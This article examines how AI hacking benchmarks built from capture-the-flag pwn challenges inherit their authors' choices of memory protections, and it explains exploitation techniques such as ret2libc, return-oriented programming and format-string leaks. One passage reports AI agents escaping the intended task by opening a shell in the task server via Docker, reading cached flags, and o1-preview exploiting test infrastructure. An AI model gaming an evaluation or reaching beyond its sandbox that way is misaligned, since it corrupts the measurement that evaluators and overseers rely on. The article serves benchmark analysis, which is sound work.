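# How AI exploitation benchmarks inherit the conventions of capture-the-flag pwn challenges

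## What a pwn challenge is and what its protections do

A capture-the-flag competition (CTF) is a computer security contest in which organisers hide short secret strings, called flags, in deliberately vulnerable programs and websites. Players submit the flags to prove that they got past the defences. In a pwn challenge, the player exploits a flaw in a compiled program, usually a memory-corruption bug. People wrote these puzzles for other people to learn from and compete on. Researchers have since collected many of them into benchmarks that count the flags an AI system recovers to measure how well it can exploit software.

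Capture-the-flag contests began at DEF CON, a US hacker conference. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) dates the first to 1993, while Better Internet for Kids, a European Union website, gives 1996. ENISA (2021), the EU's cybersecurity agency, based its statistics on 879 public events. *CTF for education* (2026) sorts the contests into four formats: attack-based, defence-based, jeopardy, and gamified events and wargames. Jeopardy is the most common. The organisers publish a set of separate puzzles made for the event, with harder ones usually worth more points, and players solve as many as they can as fast as they can. In an attack-defence contest, each team defends its own systems while attacking everyone else's, so the difficulty depends on the other teams.

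A jeopardy puzzle stands alone and has one right answer, which makes it easy to reuse. A script can grade an attempt by comparing two strings, which Shao and colleagues give as one reason CTF tasks are suitable for testing language models. Pwn is one category of puzzle, alongside cryptography, forensics, reverse engineering, web security and miscellaneous.

Usually, a small program runs on the organisers' server, which also holds the flag, and accepts input over a network port. The player gets a copy of the program without the flag, studies it, builds an exploit that works locally and then tries it on the server. harbinger01, a competitor who wrote about a beginner challenge from the NorthSec security conference, received a single program file and an instruction to read the flag from a remote machine running the same program. Some organisers provide more files. *Format String Exploitation*,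 a write-up by the security company NVISO, covers a 2024 challenge from the picoCTF competition. Players got four files, and the write-up works from the program, its source code (about thirty lines of C), and the C library and loader that go with it.

### The stack overflow

C does not check whether data fits in the space reserved for it, so programmers have to, and they often get it wrong. According to figures in the Open Source Security Foundation's *Compiler Options Hardening Guide for C and C++* (2025), 70% of Microsoft's security defects between 2006 and 2018 were memory safety failures. The textbook example of such a failure is the stack buffer overflow.

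When a program calls a function, it sets aside a block of memory on the stack. The block holds the function's local variables, which may include a buffer, a fixed amount of space for input. It also holds the return address, the location of the instruction where the program resumes after the function finishes. In the NorthSec program, the buffer comes first, then a saved pointer that helps the program find the calling function's block, then the return address. Input fills the buffer toward the return address, so if the function copies input without checking its length, a long enough input overwrites the saved pointer and then the return address.

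Nothing visible happens until the function finishes and the processor jumps to whatever address is now stored there. Random bytes seldom point to anything the processor can run, so the program usually crashes. If the bytes form a valid address that the attacker chose, the program continues from that address.

harbinger01 splits the attacker's job into two parts: take over the program's intended flow, then make it follow the flow the attacker wants. An overflow with no protections in the way delivers the first part. The second part takes a destination, meaning some code worth running and knowledge of where in memory it lies. Each of the protections below gets in the way of one part or the other.

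None of these protections repairs the flaw. As OpenSSF explains, a protected program may still crash when someone triggers the flaw, and a crash is better than a takeover. That is a reasonable tradeoff for a server's owner, but a crash doesn't help a CTF player because it yields no flag.

### NX

The simplest destination is the buffer itself. The attacker includes machine code in the input and points the return address at it. NX, short for non-executable, marks the stack and other data memory as areas where the processor may not run code, so the attacker can still overflow the buffer and inject code but can't run it there.

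An attacker facing NX has to use code that is already in memory. The attacker can redirect the program into the C library, which is called ret2libc, or chain short fragments of existing code, which is called return-oriented programming. Either way, the attacker needs to know the address of that code.

NX depends on the linker, the operating system and the processor. The linker, which joins compiled pieces into a finished program, records in the file whether the stack should be executable. The operating system reads that record when it loads the program, and the processor enforces it. Ubuntu's *Process and memory protections* warns that some manufacturers shipped machines with the processor feature turned off in the firmware, a setting that Ubuntu's kernel has ignored since version 11.04. Modern compilers add the non-executable mark by default. If the mark is missing, according to OpenSSF,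 the system has to assume that the program may need an executable stack. The NorthSec program had no mark, and its stack could run code.

### The stack canary

A canary is a secret value that sits between a function's local variables and its return address. The compiler adds instructions that put the value there when the function starts and compare it with a reference copy when the function ends. If the two differ, the program terminates before it uses the return address. An overflow that runs from the buffer to the return address also overwrites the canary, so the check detects it.

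To get past the canary, an attacker needs either its value, so as to write it back unchanged, or a flaw that allows writing to the return address without overwriting the canary. A format-string leak can reveal the value. Functions in C's printf family take a template with codes that stand for values to be filled in. If a program uses the attacker's input as the template, the attacker can include codes that make the program print the contents of its memory. The same mistake can also allow writing to memory, as NVISO describes.

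The canary check is a compile-time choice, although the canary's value is random. OpenSSF lists compiler settings that range from protecting only functions with character arrays above a certain size to protecting all functions, and recommends one in between. A program can therefore contain canaries and still lack one in the function with the flaw.

### ASLR and PIE

Address space layout randomization (ASLR) moves the regions of a program's memory to new places on every run, so an address that worked once will probably be wrong the next time. This most directly hinders ret2libc, which needs the address of a library function. According to Ubuntu's *Address Space Layout Randomization (ASLR)*, the kernel places the stack and the heap (the region for memory that a program requests as it runs), while the loader places the program and its shared libraries. A host-wide setting controls how much is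 randomized. A value of 0 turns randomization off, 1 moves the stack and the libraries, among other things, and 2, the default on most systems, also moves the heap.

The program's own code can change address from run to run only if its author compiled it as a position-independent executable (PIE). Without PIE, the stack and libraries still move, but the code stays at fixed addresses, which a player can read from the copy of the program that the organisers handed out.

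When both protections are on, the attacker needs a leaked address. A library moves as a block, so the distances between its functions stay the same, and an attacker who has the same version of the library can use the address of one function to work out the others. The picoCTF program prints the address of a library function when it starts. NVISO remarks that the challenge's creators did this deliberately to make the puzzle easier, and that players would otherwise have had to find a leak themselves.

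The author sets one half of this protection, PIE, when building the program, and whoever runs the machine sets the other half, ASLR. A single program can also be launched with randomization off on a host that otherwise randomizes everything, as Linux Audit's *Linux and ASLR* describes.

### RELRO

The addresses of shared library functions are not set until the libraries are loaded, so a program keeps a table of them, the global offset table (GOT), which the loader fills in. Under lazy binding, the loader looks up each function only when the program first calls it, so the table has to stay writable. An attacker who can write to a memory location of their choice can replace a function's entry so that the next call to it goes to an address they chose. This does not overwrite a return address, so a canary does not detect it.

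RELRO (relocation read-only) has two forms. Partial RELRO makes some of the tables read-only after loading but leaves the entries for lazily bound functions writable, and OpenSSF says this is not enough to stop GOT overwrites. Full RELRO looks up every function at start-up and then makes the whole table read-only, which slows the start of programs with many library functions. The author requests either form when linking the program, and the loader applies it at load time. An attacker facing full RELRO has to find some other writable address that the program will later jump to. RELRO makes hardly any difference to a plain overflow into the return address.

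### Reading a checksec listing

Players commonly use a script called checksec to see which protections a program has. Tobias Klein wrote it in 2011, according to its project page. The tutorial *Identify security properties on Linux using checksec* runs the script on ls, the Linux utility that lists files, and on a test program that prints a greeting and was compiled without special options. It also shows what the script looks for in each case.

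| Line in the listing | ls | Test program | What checksec looks for in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| RELRO | Full | Partial | A read-only relocation segment and, for full, a mark that requests binding at start-up |
| Stack canary | Found | Not found | The name of the function that handles a failed canary check |
| NX | Enabled | Enabled | The permissions recorded for the stack |
| PIE | Enabled | None | The file type in the header |

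Everything in the last column is a trace that the compiler or linker left in the file, which limits what a reader can infer. "Canary found" means that some function in the program has the check, but not necessarily the vulnerable one. "Not found" can mean that the builder left the protection off, or that it was on but none of the program's functions met the compiler's criteria (codeblog, 2014). The test program in the table has no buffer, so a reader can infer little from its missing canary about how its author set the compiler.

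The larger gap is that a file does not contain the randomization setting of the machine that will run it, so "PIE enabled" means only that the code can move. The manual page in ManKier's *checksec* lists modes for inspecting a running process and the kernel, but these are separate from the file check, and a player normally cannot run them on the organisers' server.

harbinger01 ran into exactly this. The NorthSec program printed a banner announcing that ASLR, PIE and NX were all off. On the remote server ASLR was in fact on. The organisers had meant players to discover randomization when they moved from their own machines to the server, and the server's banner was a mistake. To add to the confusion, addresses on harbinger01's machine kept changing after the host setting had gone to 0, which the write-up puts down to an interaction with Docker, the software that ran the program in a container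 (an isolated environment that shares the host's kernel). This matters for benchmarks as well, because Shao and colleagues run every pwn challenge in a Docker container. The evaluator's machine then has a say in how the program's memory is laid out, and two laboratories with identical challenge files could in principle be setting slightly different puzzles.

A list of protections also leaves out any help the program gives the player. The NorthSec program prints the address of its buffer each time it prompts for input. Address randomization (ASLR) therefore hinders the player very little, though a full inspection of the server would still have shown that it was on.

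A missing protection does not always reflect a decision by the challenge's author. In 2014, by codeblog's estimate, 91.5% of Ubuntu's package archive was built with some hardening, compared with 55.2% of Debian's. According to Ubuntu's *Default compiler and linker flags*, PIE became the default in version 16.10 on ordinary 64-bit PCs and in 17.10 on all architectures. A challenge from 2013 may therefore lack PIE only because the compiler did not enable it by default. If a challenge built on Ubuntu in 2023 lacks PIE, its author is much more likely to have disabled it deliberately. An executable stack is better evidence of intent than missing PIE, since compilers have long marked the stack non-executable by default.

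A company or a Linux distribution turns protections on to keep attackers out, within what performance and compatibility allow, but a challenge author has to leave a way in, and the protection settings help determine which way that is. Shao and colleagues say the difficulty of pwn challenges varies with these settings. In an easy challenge the player may be able to inject code through an overflow, while a better protected one may require attacking the heap. Solving either one adds a single flag to a model's total, so it is unclear what a flag count means when challenge authors chose the protections.

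## How authors choose protections to teach one technique

Exercise writers often state which protection a puzzle is about. Fusion, for example, is a series of fifteen exercises, which Detectify's *Fusion Challenges* describes as a progression from an earlier series, Protostar. VulnHub's *Exploit Exercises Fusion v2* lists its subjects as address randomization, PIE, non-executable memory, stack canaries and source fortification, a compiler option that adds length checks to some library calls.

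### Courses that add one protection at a time

Fusion's opening level has no protections, and the program prints the address of its own input buffer. The player injects code and makes the program jump to it. *Fusion 0x00* (2020), a solver's account, calls the level a warm-up. Exploit Education, which publishes the series, describes the next level in *Level 01* as the same program with address randomization on and the leak removed. The line that printed the address is still in the source code, but it is commented out.

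The player no longer knows where injected code will land. But the author did not build the program as a PIE, so its own code stays at fixed addresses (Depth of Code, 2013). In *Fusion 04 exploit write-up*, Sanfèlix (2013) got through the level easily by finding an instruction in that code that jumps to the stack, wherever the stack is.

According to Exploit Education, the next level introduces non-executable memory (NX), ret2libc and return-oriented programming, and keeps randomization on and PIE off. Injected code, which solved both earlier levels, does not run here, so Sanfèlix had to switch to return-oriented programming. Level 04 adds PIE and the canary, leaving RELRO as the only protection turned off in Exploit Education's settings table for that level. In these early levels, a new setting usually breaks whatever worked on the level before.

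University courses also choose protections to teach one technique, sometimes using the same program throughout. *Tut04*, a Georgia Tech tutorial on canaries, compiles one short password program four times, with NX and the canary each on or off. PIE is off and RELRO is partial in all four. Students then attack a version whose canary is a constant they can read in the program and write back unchanged. checksec doesn't help in judging such a canary because it doesn't check how the program picks the value.

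The tutorial's lab, *Lab04*, has ten more levels on canary schemes, with names such as "weak-random" and "terminator". In another edition of the course, *Lab04* covers NX and ASLR instead. It tells students that data memory will not be executable from that week on, and asks where they will put their code. *Linux bypassing NX bit with return-to-libc*, a lab sheet from a different course, describes its challenges as similar to those of the previous topic, but with stack protections and a non-executable stack added.

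Authors also turn off protections that would require students to learn other techniques. In slides on ret2libc, Dartmouth compiles the example with NX on and the canary off, then disables address randomization on the machine. The overflow would fail before the program reached the library if the canary were on, and randomization would force students to find the library first. Bypassing either protection is a separate lesson, so the slides leave NX as the only obstacle.

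### One overflow under five settings

Suppose a program asks for a name, copies the answer into a small buffer without checking its length, and exits. It has no other flaw and prints only fixed messages. The player has a copy of the program and of the C library it uses. The author builds the program with five settings: no protections, NX, NX with PIE, NX with a canary, and all protections. PIE has no effect unless the host randomizes addresses, so in this example the host randomizes them only for the two builds with PIE.

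With no protections enabled, the player can inject code into a buffer and overwrite the return address with the buffer's address. The player only has to find that address, which does not change between runs.

NX blocks this method, so the player turns to ret2libc, or return-into-libc. A 2002 USENIX Security paper explains that patches for a non-executable stack cannot detect this attack because it uses existing code. Dartmouth divides the work into finding a library function that runs a command, finding the command's text in memory, and passing that text to the function as its argument. With randomization off, the addresses of the function and the text are fixed.

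The same idea works with smaller pieces of code in return-oriented programming, which the CTF team KITCTF (2025) covers after NX in its slides. *Lab 06*, from a Bucharest course (ocw.cs.pub.ro), adds that an attacker can call an existing function to make the stack executable again. NX therefore prevents an exploit from starting with injected code, but the exploit may still be able to run injected code later.

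With NX and PIE, the player can still use the overflow to replace the return address but doesn't know any valid address to put there. In a build with NX and randomization but no PIE, the program's own code stays at a fixed address. The player can return into that code to print the address of a library function, then go back to the start of the program for a second overflow.

The attacker still needs an address from the running program, and the example program never prints one. A leak is not always necessary, though, because the system moves memory in whole pages, which leaves the last digits of an address unchanged. The solver of *Pristina Stack*, a challenge from the BSides Prishtina 2026 competition, saw this in five consecutive runs. If there is something useful nearby, an overflow that replaces only those digits can redirect the program to it without a leak. The description of Fusion's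 Level 04 mentions this technique with the words "Partial overwrites ahoy!"

In the build with NX and a canary, by contrast, the player knows every address but can't use any of them, because an overflow that reaches the return address also overwrites the canary, and the program terminates before the function returns. An overflow that stops short of the canary is useful only if it can change a neighbouring variable that matters. Otherwise the player has to learn the canary's value and write it back.

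With every protection enabled, the player needs both the canary and an address, and the overflow can't provide either. The overflow gives the player control only when the function returns, and the function returns normally only if the canary is intact, so the player must leak the values first. The leak must come from the same run, because restarting the program changes both values. RELRO adds no protection against an overflow into the return address.

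The example program has no leak, so it would be a bad puzzle with every protection turned on. An author who wants players to get past all the protections has to add a second flaw or give players some of the information that a leak would reveal.

### The same settings in published challenges

Each of the five builds resembles a real challenge. The NorthSec program discussed earlier is close to the first. *Tut06*, Georgia Tech's tutorial on return-oriented programming, fits the second. *CSCG 2024* is a solver's guide to Intro to Pwning 1, a challenge with the same settings as Pristina Stack. *boot2root CTF 2020* (0xbigshaq, 2020) describes a challenge called Canned. *Cyhub CTF 2025* is an account of Stack Guardian by the challenge's author.

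| Nearest build | Challenge | Protections | Supplied besides the overflow | Published solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on | NorthSec 2025 pwn-1 | NX, canary, PIE and RELRO off; ASLR on at the server | Printed buffer address | Inject code |
| NX | Georgia Tech Tut06 | NX and ASLR on, RELRO partial; canary and PIE off | Printed stack and library addresses | ret2libc |
| NX with PIE | CSCG Intro to Pwning 1 | NX, PIE and full RELRO on; canary off | Format-string flaw, helper function | Leak a program address, return to the helper |
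| NX with PIE | Pristina Stack | NX, PIE and full RELRO on; canary off | Format-string flaw, C library | Leak a library address, then ret2libc |
| NX with a canary | boot2root Canned | NX, canary and ASLR on; PIE off | Format-string flaw | Leak the canary, then a library address, then ret2libc |
| Everything on | Cyhub Stack Guardian | NX, canary, PIE and ASLR on | Format-string flaw | Leak the canary and a program address, then a library address, then ret2libc |

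The last column gives the task setters' own solution for Stack Guardian and Tut06, and a solver's solution for the others. The solver's approach is probably what the author intended, but it may not be. The accounts of Canned and Stack Guardian omit the RELRO setting.

Canned and Stack Guardian are useful to compare because they differ mainly in PIE. In Canned, the solver used the format-string leak only for the canary. The program's code was at fixed addresses, so a first overflow could use it to print a library address and restart the program's main function. A second overflow then carried out ret2libc. Stack Guardian randomizes the address of the program's code too, but the flaw that leaks the canary also leaks a program address in the same line of output. PIE therefore requires the player to use one extra value and do a subtraction, and the rest of the solution is nearly the same.

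PIE matters even less in Pristina Stack. Its solver leaked one address from the program and one from the library, then built the exploit entirely from library code. It never used the program's address, so the exploit would presumably have been the same with PIE off.

Pristina Stack and Intro to Pwning 1 have the same types of flaw and the same protection settings, so their checksec listings would match. Yet CSCG's organisers call Intro to Pwning 1 introductory, while Pristina Stack was rated medium and worth 399 points. The clearest difference comes after the leak. Intro to Pwning 1 contains a function that opens a command shell, so the player only has to return to it. In Pristina Stack, the player has to locate a library function, find the text of the command and set up the argument.

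In both challenges, full RELRO may help keep the player on the overflow route, since without it a player might be able to use the format-string flaw to overwrite the function table and skip the overflow. Pristina Stack's solver saw full RELRO and immediately ruled out that overwrite. Neither challenge's organisers explain why they chose this protection.

### What authors supply along with the flaw

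The function in Intro to Pwning 1 follows a common convention. A helper function, which players often call a "win function", prints the flag or opens a shell, but nothing in the program's normal operation calls it. The player only has to redirect the program there. In picoCTF's 2019 challenge Overflow 1, players who have beaten the first overflow now have to change the return address to the flag function, according to the challenge description reproduced in CTFtime's *Overflow 1*. The first of the eight exercises in ROP Emporium, a series on return-oriented programming, also uses a win function, according to *ROP Emporium ret2win x64*.

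A helper function changes which protections matter. According to HackTricks, a reference site, authors turn PIE off in such puzzles so that the function's address stays fixed. NX hardly matters, since the helper is ordinary program code. evyatar9's write-up shows that picoCTF's 2022 challenge Buffer overflow 1 has NX, PIE and the canary all off. Its flag sums up the lesson as "addresses are easy", with digits in place of some letters. The solution returns to an address in the program's own code, so it would have worked with NX on.

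When a program has no helper function, ret2libc is the natural next step. In *DEP & ASLR*, a set of slides from a CTF team, ddaa uses the "magic" function from students' first homework as an example of returning to existing code. ddaa then says it is normal for a program to have no such function, and moves on to libc.

Authors can also have the program print an address, so that the player doesn't have to find a leak. In a CSAW warm-up listed on CTFtime, a site for competition results and write-ups, the server sends the address of the helper function as soon as a player connects. Tut06 prints two library addresses, with the stated aim of making the tutorial easier. As in the picoCTF program described earlier, one library address is enough to locate the rest of the library.

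pwn.college's *Return Oriented Programming*, part of a training platform that universities use for courses, varies the help from level to level. It begins with a helper function and then splits the helper into stages that the player has to call in sequence. Later levels provide a stack address, withdraw it, take away a code fragment that makes system calls, and then provide a library address. Up to that level, the descriptions mention no change in protections.

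Authors often teach the format-string leak on its own before using it as a step in a longer exploit. pwn.college's *Format String Exploits* (2024) has 24 levels, with lectures on leaking data and then on writing it. Stack Guardian uses the leak as the first half of a harder task. Its author describes the challenge as a chain of a format-string flaw and return-oriented programming, so a player who has practised only overflows can't start it.

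Supplying the C library saves players a different kind of work, because a leaked address is of limited use if they don't know the library's version. A challenge's protection settings don't show whether the library was supplied. Pristina Stack's solver received both the library and its loader, called this standard for pwn challenges, and ran the program with them locally to match the server. 0xbigshaq did not have the library for Canned, so the solution also had to identify the server's version by looking up the leaked address in a database of known libraries.

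Authors usually plant the flaw themselves and keep the program around it small. The simplest puzzles have only one flaw. MetaCTF's *Flash CTF*, a solution written by the organiser, covers a program with a short buffer next to a true-or-false variable. The player receives the source code and overflows the buffer slightly to set the variable to true, and the program then outputs the flag. Unicorn's *Exploit Education* (2024) describes the same exercise at the start of another series, Phoenix. This attack never reaches the return address and runs no injected code, so most protections would not affect it.

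Later puzzles can contain more than one planted flaw. The solver of Intro to Pwning 1 counted three vulnerabilities in a short program and needed two of them. Authors can also start from existing software, as Fusion's Level 04 does by adding vulnerabilities to a small web server. The level also includes a delay that grows with the number of wrong characters in a password. A comment in the code describes the delay as a defence against guessing, but players can use the response time to work out how close a guess is. Timing attacks are one of the level's stated subjects.

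Players can also count on some solution working on the organisers' server, though a published one may need adjusting. Stack Guardian's author published the full exploit, and CSCG's organisers provided a video walkthrough of Intro to Pwning 1. They ran the challenge for a second year, knowing that public write-ups existed, because they thought newcomers would find it useful. But they warned players that the video's solution did not fully work. On their servers, one of the addresses it used would nearly always contain the newline byte, and the program stops reading input at that byte. Choosing another address fixes the problem.

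Players can sometimes find a shorter solution than the one the author intended. Tut06 strongly advises students against using OneGadget, a tool that searches the C library for a single fragment that opens a shell, because it would make several of the exercises too easy. The staff want students to learn to build the chain themselves. They also tell students to remember the tool for CTF contests outside the class, where players only need to get the flag.

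### Whether CTF programs have weak protections

Many beginner CTF exercises leave protections off, as Buffer overflow 1 does, but not all do. Intro to Pwning 1 is also for newcomers, and the canary is the only protection missing from its checksec listing. Its organisers say in the description that modern mitigations have made exploitation less straightforward than it used to be, and they offer the challenge as an introduction to those conditions. Stack Guardian, rated medium, has NX, PIE, ASLR and a canary all on.

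These are a few challenges that someone happened to write about, so they can't show how common each combination is. They do show that a puzzle can have strong protections and still be accessible if the author provides a way around them. In Stack Guardian, the format-string flaw lets an attacker read the canary and the program's location in memory. A real program with the same protections but no such flaw would be far harder to exploit.

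Protections can also get weaker as a series goes on. Exploit Education lists every protection in its table as off for a late Fusion level about format strings, and it lists a heap level with PIE and randomization on but NX off. Neither level comes with a description or source code, so the player must first work out what the program does. Ranking Fusion's levels by their number of protections would put the format-string level near the beginning.

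pwn.college separates the two things explicitly. Its *Memory Errors* (2023) levels start with overflows that change a value in memory and then move on to the return address, and pwn.college's *Memory Errors* on another host has a later level that repeats the overflow in a PIE. Many tasks in its courses come in an easy and a hard version. According to pwn.college's *Module 6*, the hard version is identical from a security perspective but lacks the helpful debugging output, and usually the source code too. pwn.college's *Module 6* adds that buffer lengths and other details may differ, so the player has to recover them from the compiled program. Here difficulty rises while the protections stay the same.

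Authors generally choose protection settings on purpose, which is a better generalisation than saying the settings are weak. The evidence is strongest where an author publishes a table of settings or builds the same program with different ones. Some challenge titles also name the setting. On the training site Root Me, *ELF x86* lists one stack overflow challenge as "No NX", for 25 points, and another as "PIE", for 30. The two run on different processor types, so the gap in points doesn't measure how much difficulty PIE adds.

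Sometimes the program itself contains evidence that its author chose the protections. Pristina Stack's author left a record of the compiler options in the file, including an explicit instruction to omit canaries, so the missing canary was a decision and not an old compiler's default. Another option turns off Intel's control-flow checks, a newer defence that restricts where a program may jump and that the four checksec lines described earlier do not cover. The write-up of Canned reports that PIE was off but not how the author built the program, so a reader can't tell whether that was a choice.

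## Which challenges AI benchmarks took over, and how they were selected

The first studies that gave CTF challenges to language models were small. Shao and colleagues list earlier work with 7, 10 and 26 challenges, and note that such studies often relied on human help. InterCode-CTF, which John Yang and colleagues published in 2023, had 100 tasks, all from picoCTF, the competition which also produced Buffer overflow 1 and some of the other beginner puzzles described above.

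InterCode-CTF draws on picoCTF, a competition that Carnegie Mellon University runs for high-school students. The tasks are easy. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a later and harder benchmark, reports that InterCode-CTF's developers needed 3.5 minutes on average to solve one. By then the UK's AI Safety Institute and OpenAI were sorting the competitions in their own tests into high-school, university and professional levels. The institute rated picoCTF as high-school level and CSAW, New York University's annual competition, as university level. NYU CTF Bench draws on CSAW, and Cybench uses competitions for professionals.

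### From 568 CSAW challenges to 200

More than 3,000 students and professionals take part in CSAW's preliminary round, and over 100 teams reach the final. Shao and colleagues collected 568 CSAW challenges (567 in their conclusion) and included 200 in the benchmark. They left out the other 368 because they had not finished validating them. The benchmark has no incident response challenges because these are harder to validate.

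The team manually set up each challenge and made sure that it was still solvable after years of changes to the software packages it depended on. If a challenge needed a server, they tested whether other machines could connect to it. For the rest, they checked the configuration files and source code for anything that had gone missing since the competition. These checks establish that each challenge works, but the team doesn't claim that the 200 challenges are a representative sample of CSAW, let alone of pwn challenges in general. They list the reliance on one competition series and the uneven categories as limitations, and plan to work on both.

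Of the 200 challenges, 39 are pwn, 29 from qualifying rounds and 10 from finals. They date from 2017 to 2023, with eight each from 2019 and 2020 and three from 2017. The appendix meant to list every challenge has 38 pwn entries. It probably omits one, because the published success rates fit a total of 39. GPT-4's 7.69% on pwn, for example, is three out of 39.

The 39 challenges all carry the pwn label, but some are not typical pwn challenges. According to the appendix, my_first_pwnie asks the player to write Python code that evaluates the flag, which doesn't sound like memory corruption.

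### How packaging carries the original settings forward

Old challenges don't run easily on new machines. Shao and colleagues found that the build instructions for earlier CSAW challenges called for specific, outdated package versions. One pwn challenge from the set, Humm_sCh-t, comes with a warning that its author could run it only on Ubuntu 17.10.

The team dealt with this by storing each server challenge as a finished Docker image, a snapshot of the program and the software it needs. An evaluator downloads the image and starts it without building anything. The adjustments the team describes were made to let other machines connect. Each challenge also has a metadata file with its name, description, network address and flag, and a list of the files that the model may see. For the pwn challenge puffin, the model gets the compiled program and a readme file.

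Shao and colleagues don't discuss how this affects protection settings, but the effect can be inferred. The compiled file determines NX, the canary, PIE and RELRO, so a program that isn't recompiled keeps the settings it had in the competition. The image also contains the C library, so an exploit that depends on a particular library version still works. Only address randomization still depends on the host.

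Keeping the old builds is the sensible way to keep the challenges solvable, but it also means that a model in 2024 is tested on programs with the settings somebody picked for a student competition in, say, 2019. If the team had rebuilt every program from source on a current version of Ubuntu, the new compiler would have turned on PIE wherever an author had relied on an old default and left it unset. A player who could once return to a helper function at a fixed address would then need an address leak. The program might not have one, so the challenge would have become harder or impossible.

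The default prompt also keeps some of the competition's framing. It describes the model as a top CTF player and gives the challenge's category, name, description, point value and flag format. The category "pwn" indicates that there is something to exploit, which a human competitor would also know but someone examining ordinary software would not.

### Cybench's four competitions

Zhang and colleagues chose their tasks in two steps, beginning with the competitions. They looked for recent, professional-level competitions that had released their challenges publicly. They then scored the candidates on how many of the challenges worked, how easy they were to run, and whether they came with solutions and good write-ups. They selected four competitions. Cyber Apocalypse 2024, run by the company HackTheBox, supplied 17 tasks, SekaiCTF supplied 12 from its 2022 and 2023 editions, GlacierCTF supplied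 nine, and HKCert, a Hong Kong government competition, supplied two.

From these they picked tasks that were recent, meaningful and varied widely in difficulty. Recency reduces the risk that a model saw the solution in training, and nearly half the tasks came out after December 2023, the latest training cutoff among the tested models apart from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. "Meaningful", the loosest criterion, refers to tasks that are good proxies for real hacking skills, including some that involve publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in real software. They measured difficulty by first-solve time, which ranges from two minutes to almost 25 hours.

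Wanting recent tasks conflicts somewhat with wanting good write-ups. A detailed public solution lets the builders check that a task works, but they would not want it in a model's training data, where it may end up as the task ages.

The criteria do not include protection settings. Only two of the 40 tasks, Delulu from HackTheBox and Network Tools from SekaiCTF, are pwn. The table compares the categories in the two benchmarks, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

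| Category | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 52 (26%) | 16 (40%) |
| Reverse engineering | 51 (25.5%) | 6 (15%) |
| Pwn | 39 (19.5%) | 2 (5%) |
| Miscellaneous | 24 (12%) | 4 (10%) |
| Web | 19 (9.5%) | 8 (20%) |
| Forensics | 15 (7.5%) | 4 (10%) |
| Total | 200 | 40 |

A model could solve 95% of Cybench without exploiting a single pwn challenge, so a high score is far more evidence of skill at cryptography puzzles than at exploiting memory corruption. This matters because the US and UK AI safety institutes used Cybench to test a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI companies have widely adopted it.

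### What it means to verify a task

Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for each task that automates as many of the steps as they could and prints the flag at the end. When someone adds a task, an automated system runs its script and compares the output with the correct flag. Another check confirms that any server the task needs is running.

For a pwn task, this gives the builders a reason to leave the protections unchanged. If someone rebuilt Network Tools with a protection that its solution script couldn't bypass, the script wouldn't produce the flag and the check would fail. The check is less likely to catch changes that don't affect the exploit. A script based on Pristina Stack's published solution, for instance, would probably still work without PIE. A passing script therefore shows that one known exploit still works, but doesn't confirm that every setting is original.

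Benchmark builders also had to block solutions that no challenge author had intended. In an early version of Cybench, the agent and the task's server shared an environment, and an agent ran a Docker command that opened a shell inside the server. In another case, an agent recovered a flag from cached data left over from task setup. Zhang and colleagues separated the two environments and cleared the cache. They mention a similar case at OpenAI, where o1-preview completed a broken CTF task through a flaw in the testing infrastructure.

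In cases like these, the program's protections make no difference, because the agent never has to exploit the program. The builders found these problems, which the flag count alone wouldn't have revealed, by inspecting individual runs. They recommend that others publish their logs so that outsiders can do the same.

### How later benchmarks recombine the same tasks

Alias Robotics, a Spanish company, developed CAIBench, which it calls a meta-benchmark because it is assembled from other benchmarks. The company also uses it to test its own models. Most of CAIBench's more than 10,000 items are multiple-choice questions. The jeopardy-style part has four sets: 23 beginner-to-intermediate challenges called Base, 38 tasks from Cybench, 27 robotics challenges and 29 penetration-testing tasks.

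Sanz-Gómez and colleagues say they collected Base from Vulhub, a collection of vulnerable software environments, and from other repositories on GitHub. Two entries have "picoctf" in their names. At least nine others match tasks in NYU CTF Bench by both name and subject, among them the pwn challenges puffin and my_first_pwnie. The source column lists only "GitHub" for these, so it is an inference that they are the same challenges, but nine matches in both name and subject are unlikely to be a coincidence.

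If the match is right, a model that solves puffin gets credit in both benchmarks, so good results on both would not be fully independent evidence. The protections puffin's author chose for CSAW in 2023 would also affect both scores.

Information about the tasks also gets lost when one benchmark takes them from another. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues describe Delulu as "Basic cryptography", although Zhang and colleagues list it as pwn. The CAIBench list of Cybench challenges includes two, describeme and dinoauth, that aren't among the 40 in the Cybench paper. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues also give the number of Cybench tasks as 38 in their overview but 35 in their results. These discrepancies don't change the programs, but a reader who used the CAIBench labels to work out how much of a score came from pwn would get the wrong answer. The set has so few pwn tasks that one wrong label makes a large difference.

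### Whether anyone selected by protection settings

None of these papers describes choosing or balancing challenges by their protections. Shao and colleagues come closest when they remark that protections affect how hard a pwn challenge is, but that remark is in their description of the category and plays no part in how they picked the 200 challenges. They say they want to improve the balance between categories such as pwn and web. Cybench selected its tasks by category and first-solve time, and its two pwn tasks were too few to balance by protection. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues sort their challenges by difficulty, technique and source.

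The metadata fields that Shao and colleagues describe don't include protection settings either. A few of the summaries in their appendix do mention a protection. For example, in the summary of the challenge "unlimited subway", the player bypasses the canary by reading memory. But this only describes the intended solution, and a reader who wanted the full settings would have to run checksec on each file.

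The builders wanted working challenges across several areas of security, and protection settings are a detail of one area. The mix of settings in these benchmarks is therefore a by-product of other choices. Competition organisers chose settings for individual puzzles, with human players in mind, and benchmark builders then kept whichever puzzles still ran or came with good documentation. Nobody asked whether the resulting mix resembled the software that people use.

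The mix may still be reasonable. Cybench's tasks all date from 2022 or later, when compilers normally enabled NX and PIE unless the challenge author disabled them. Selection by validation could also have favoured simple programs with few dependencies, which are easier to keep running, but the papers don't compare the challenges they kept with those they left out. Finding out would require inspecting the challenge files.

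### New tests in the same form

Writing new challenges avoids some of these problems. Meta's CyberSecEval is a series of security tests for language models, and *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the third version. One part measures whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in a small program. None of the programs come from an old competition. The previous version introduced software-generated tests because a model may already know about published vulnerabilities from its training data.

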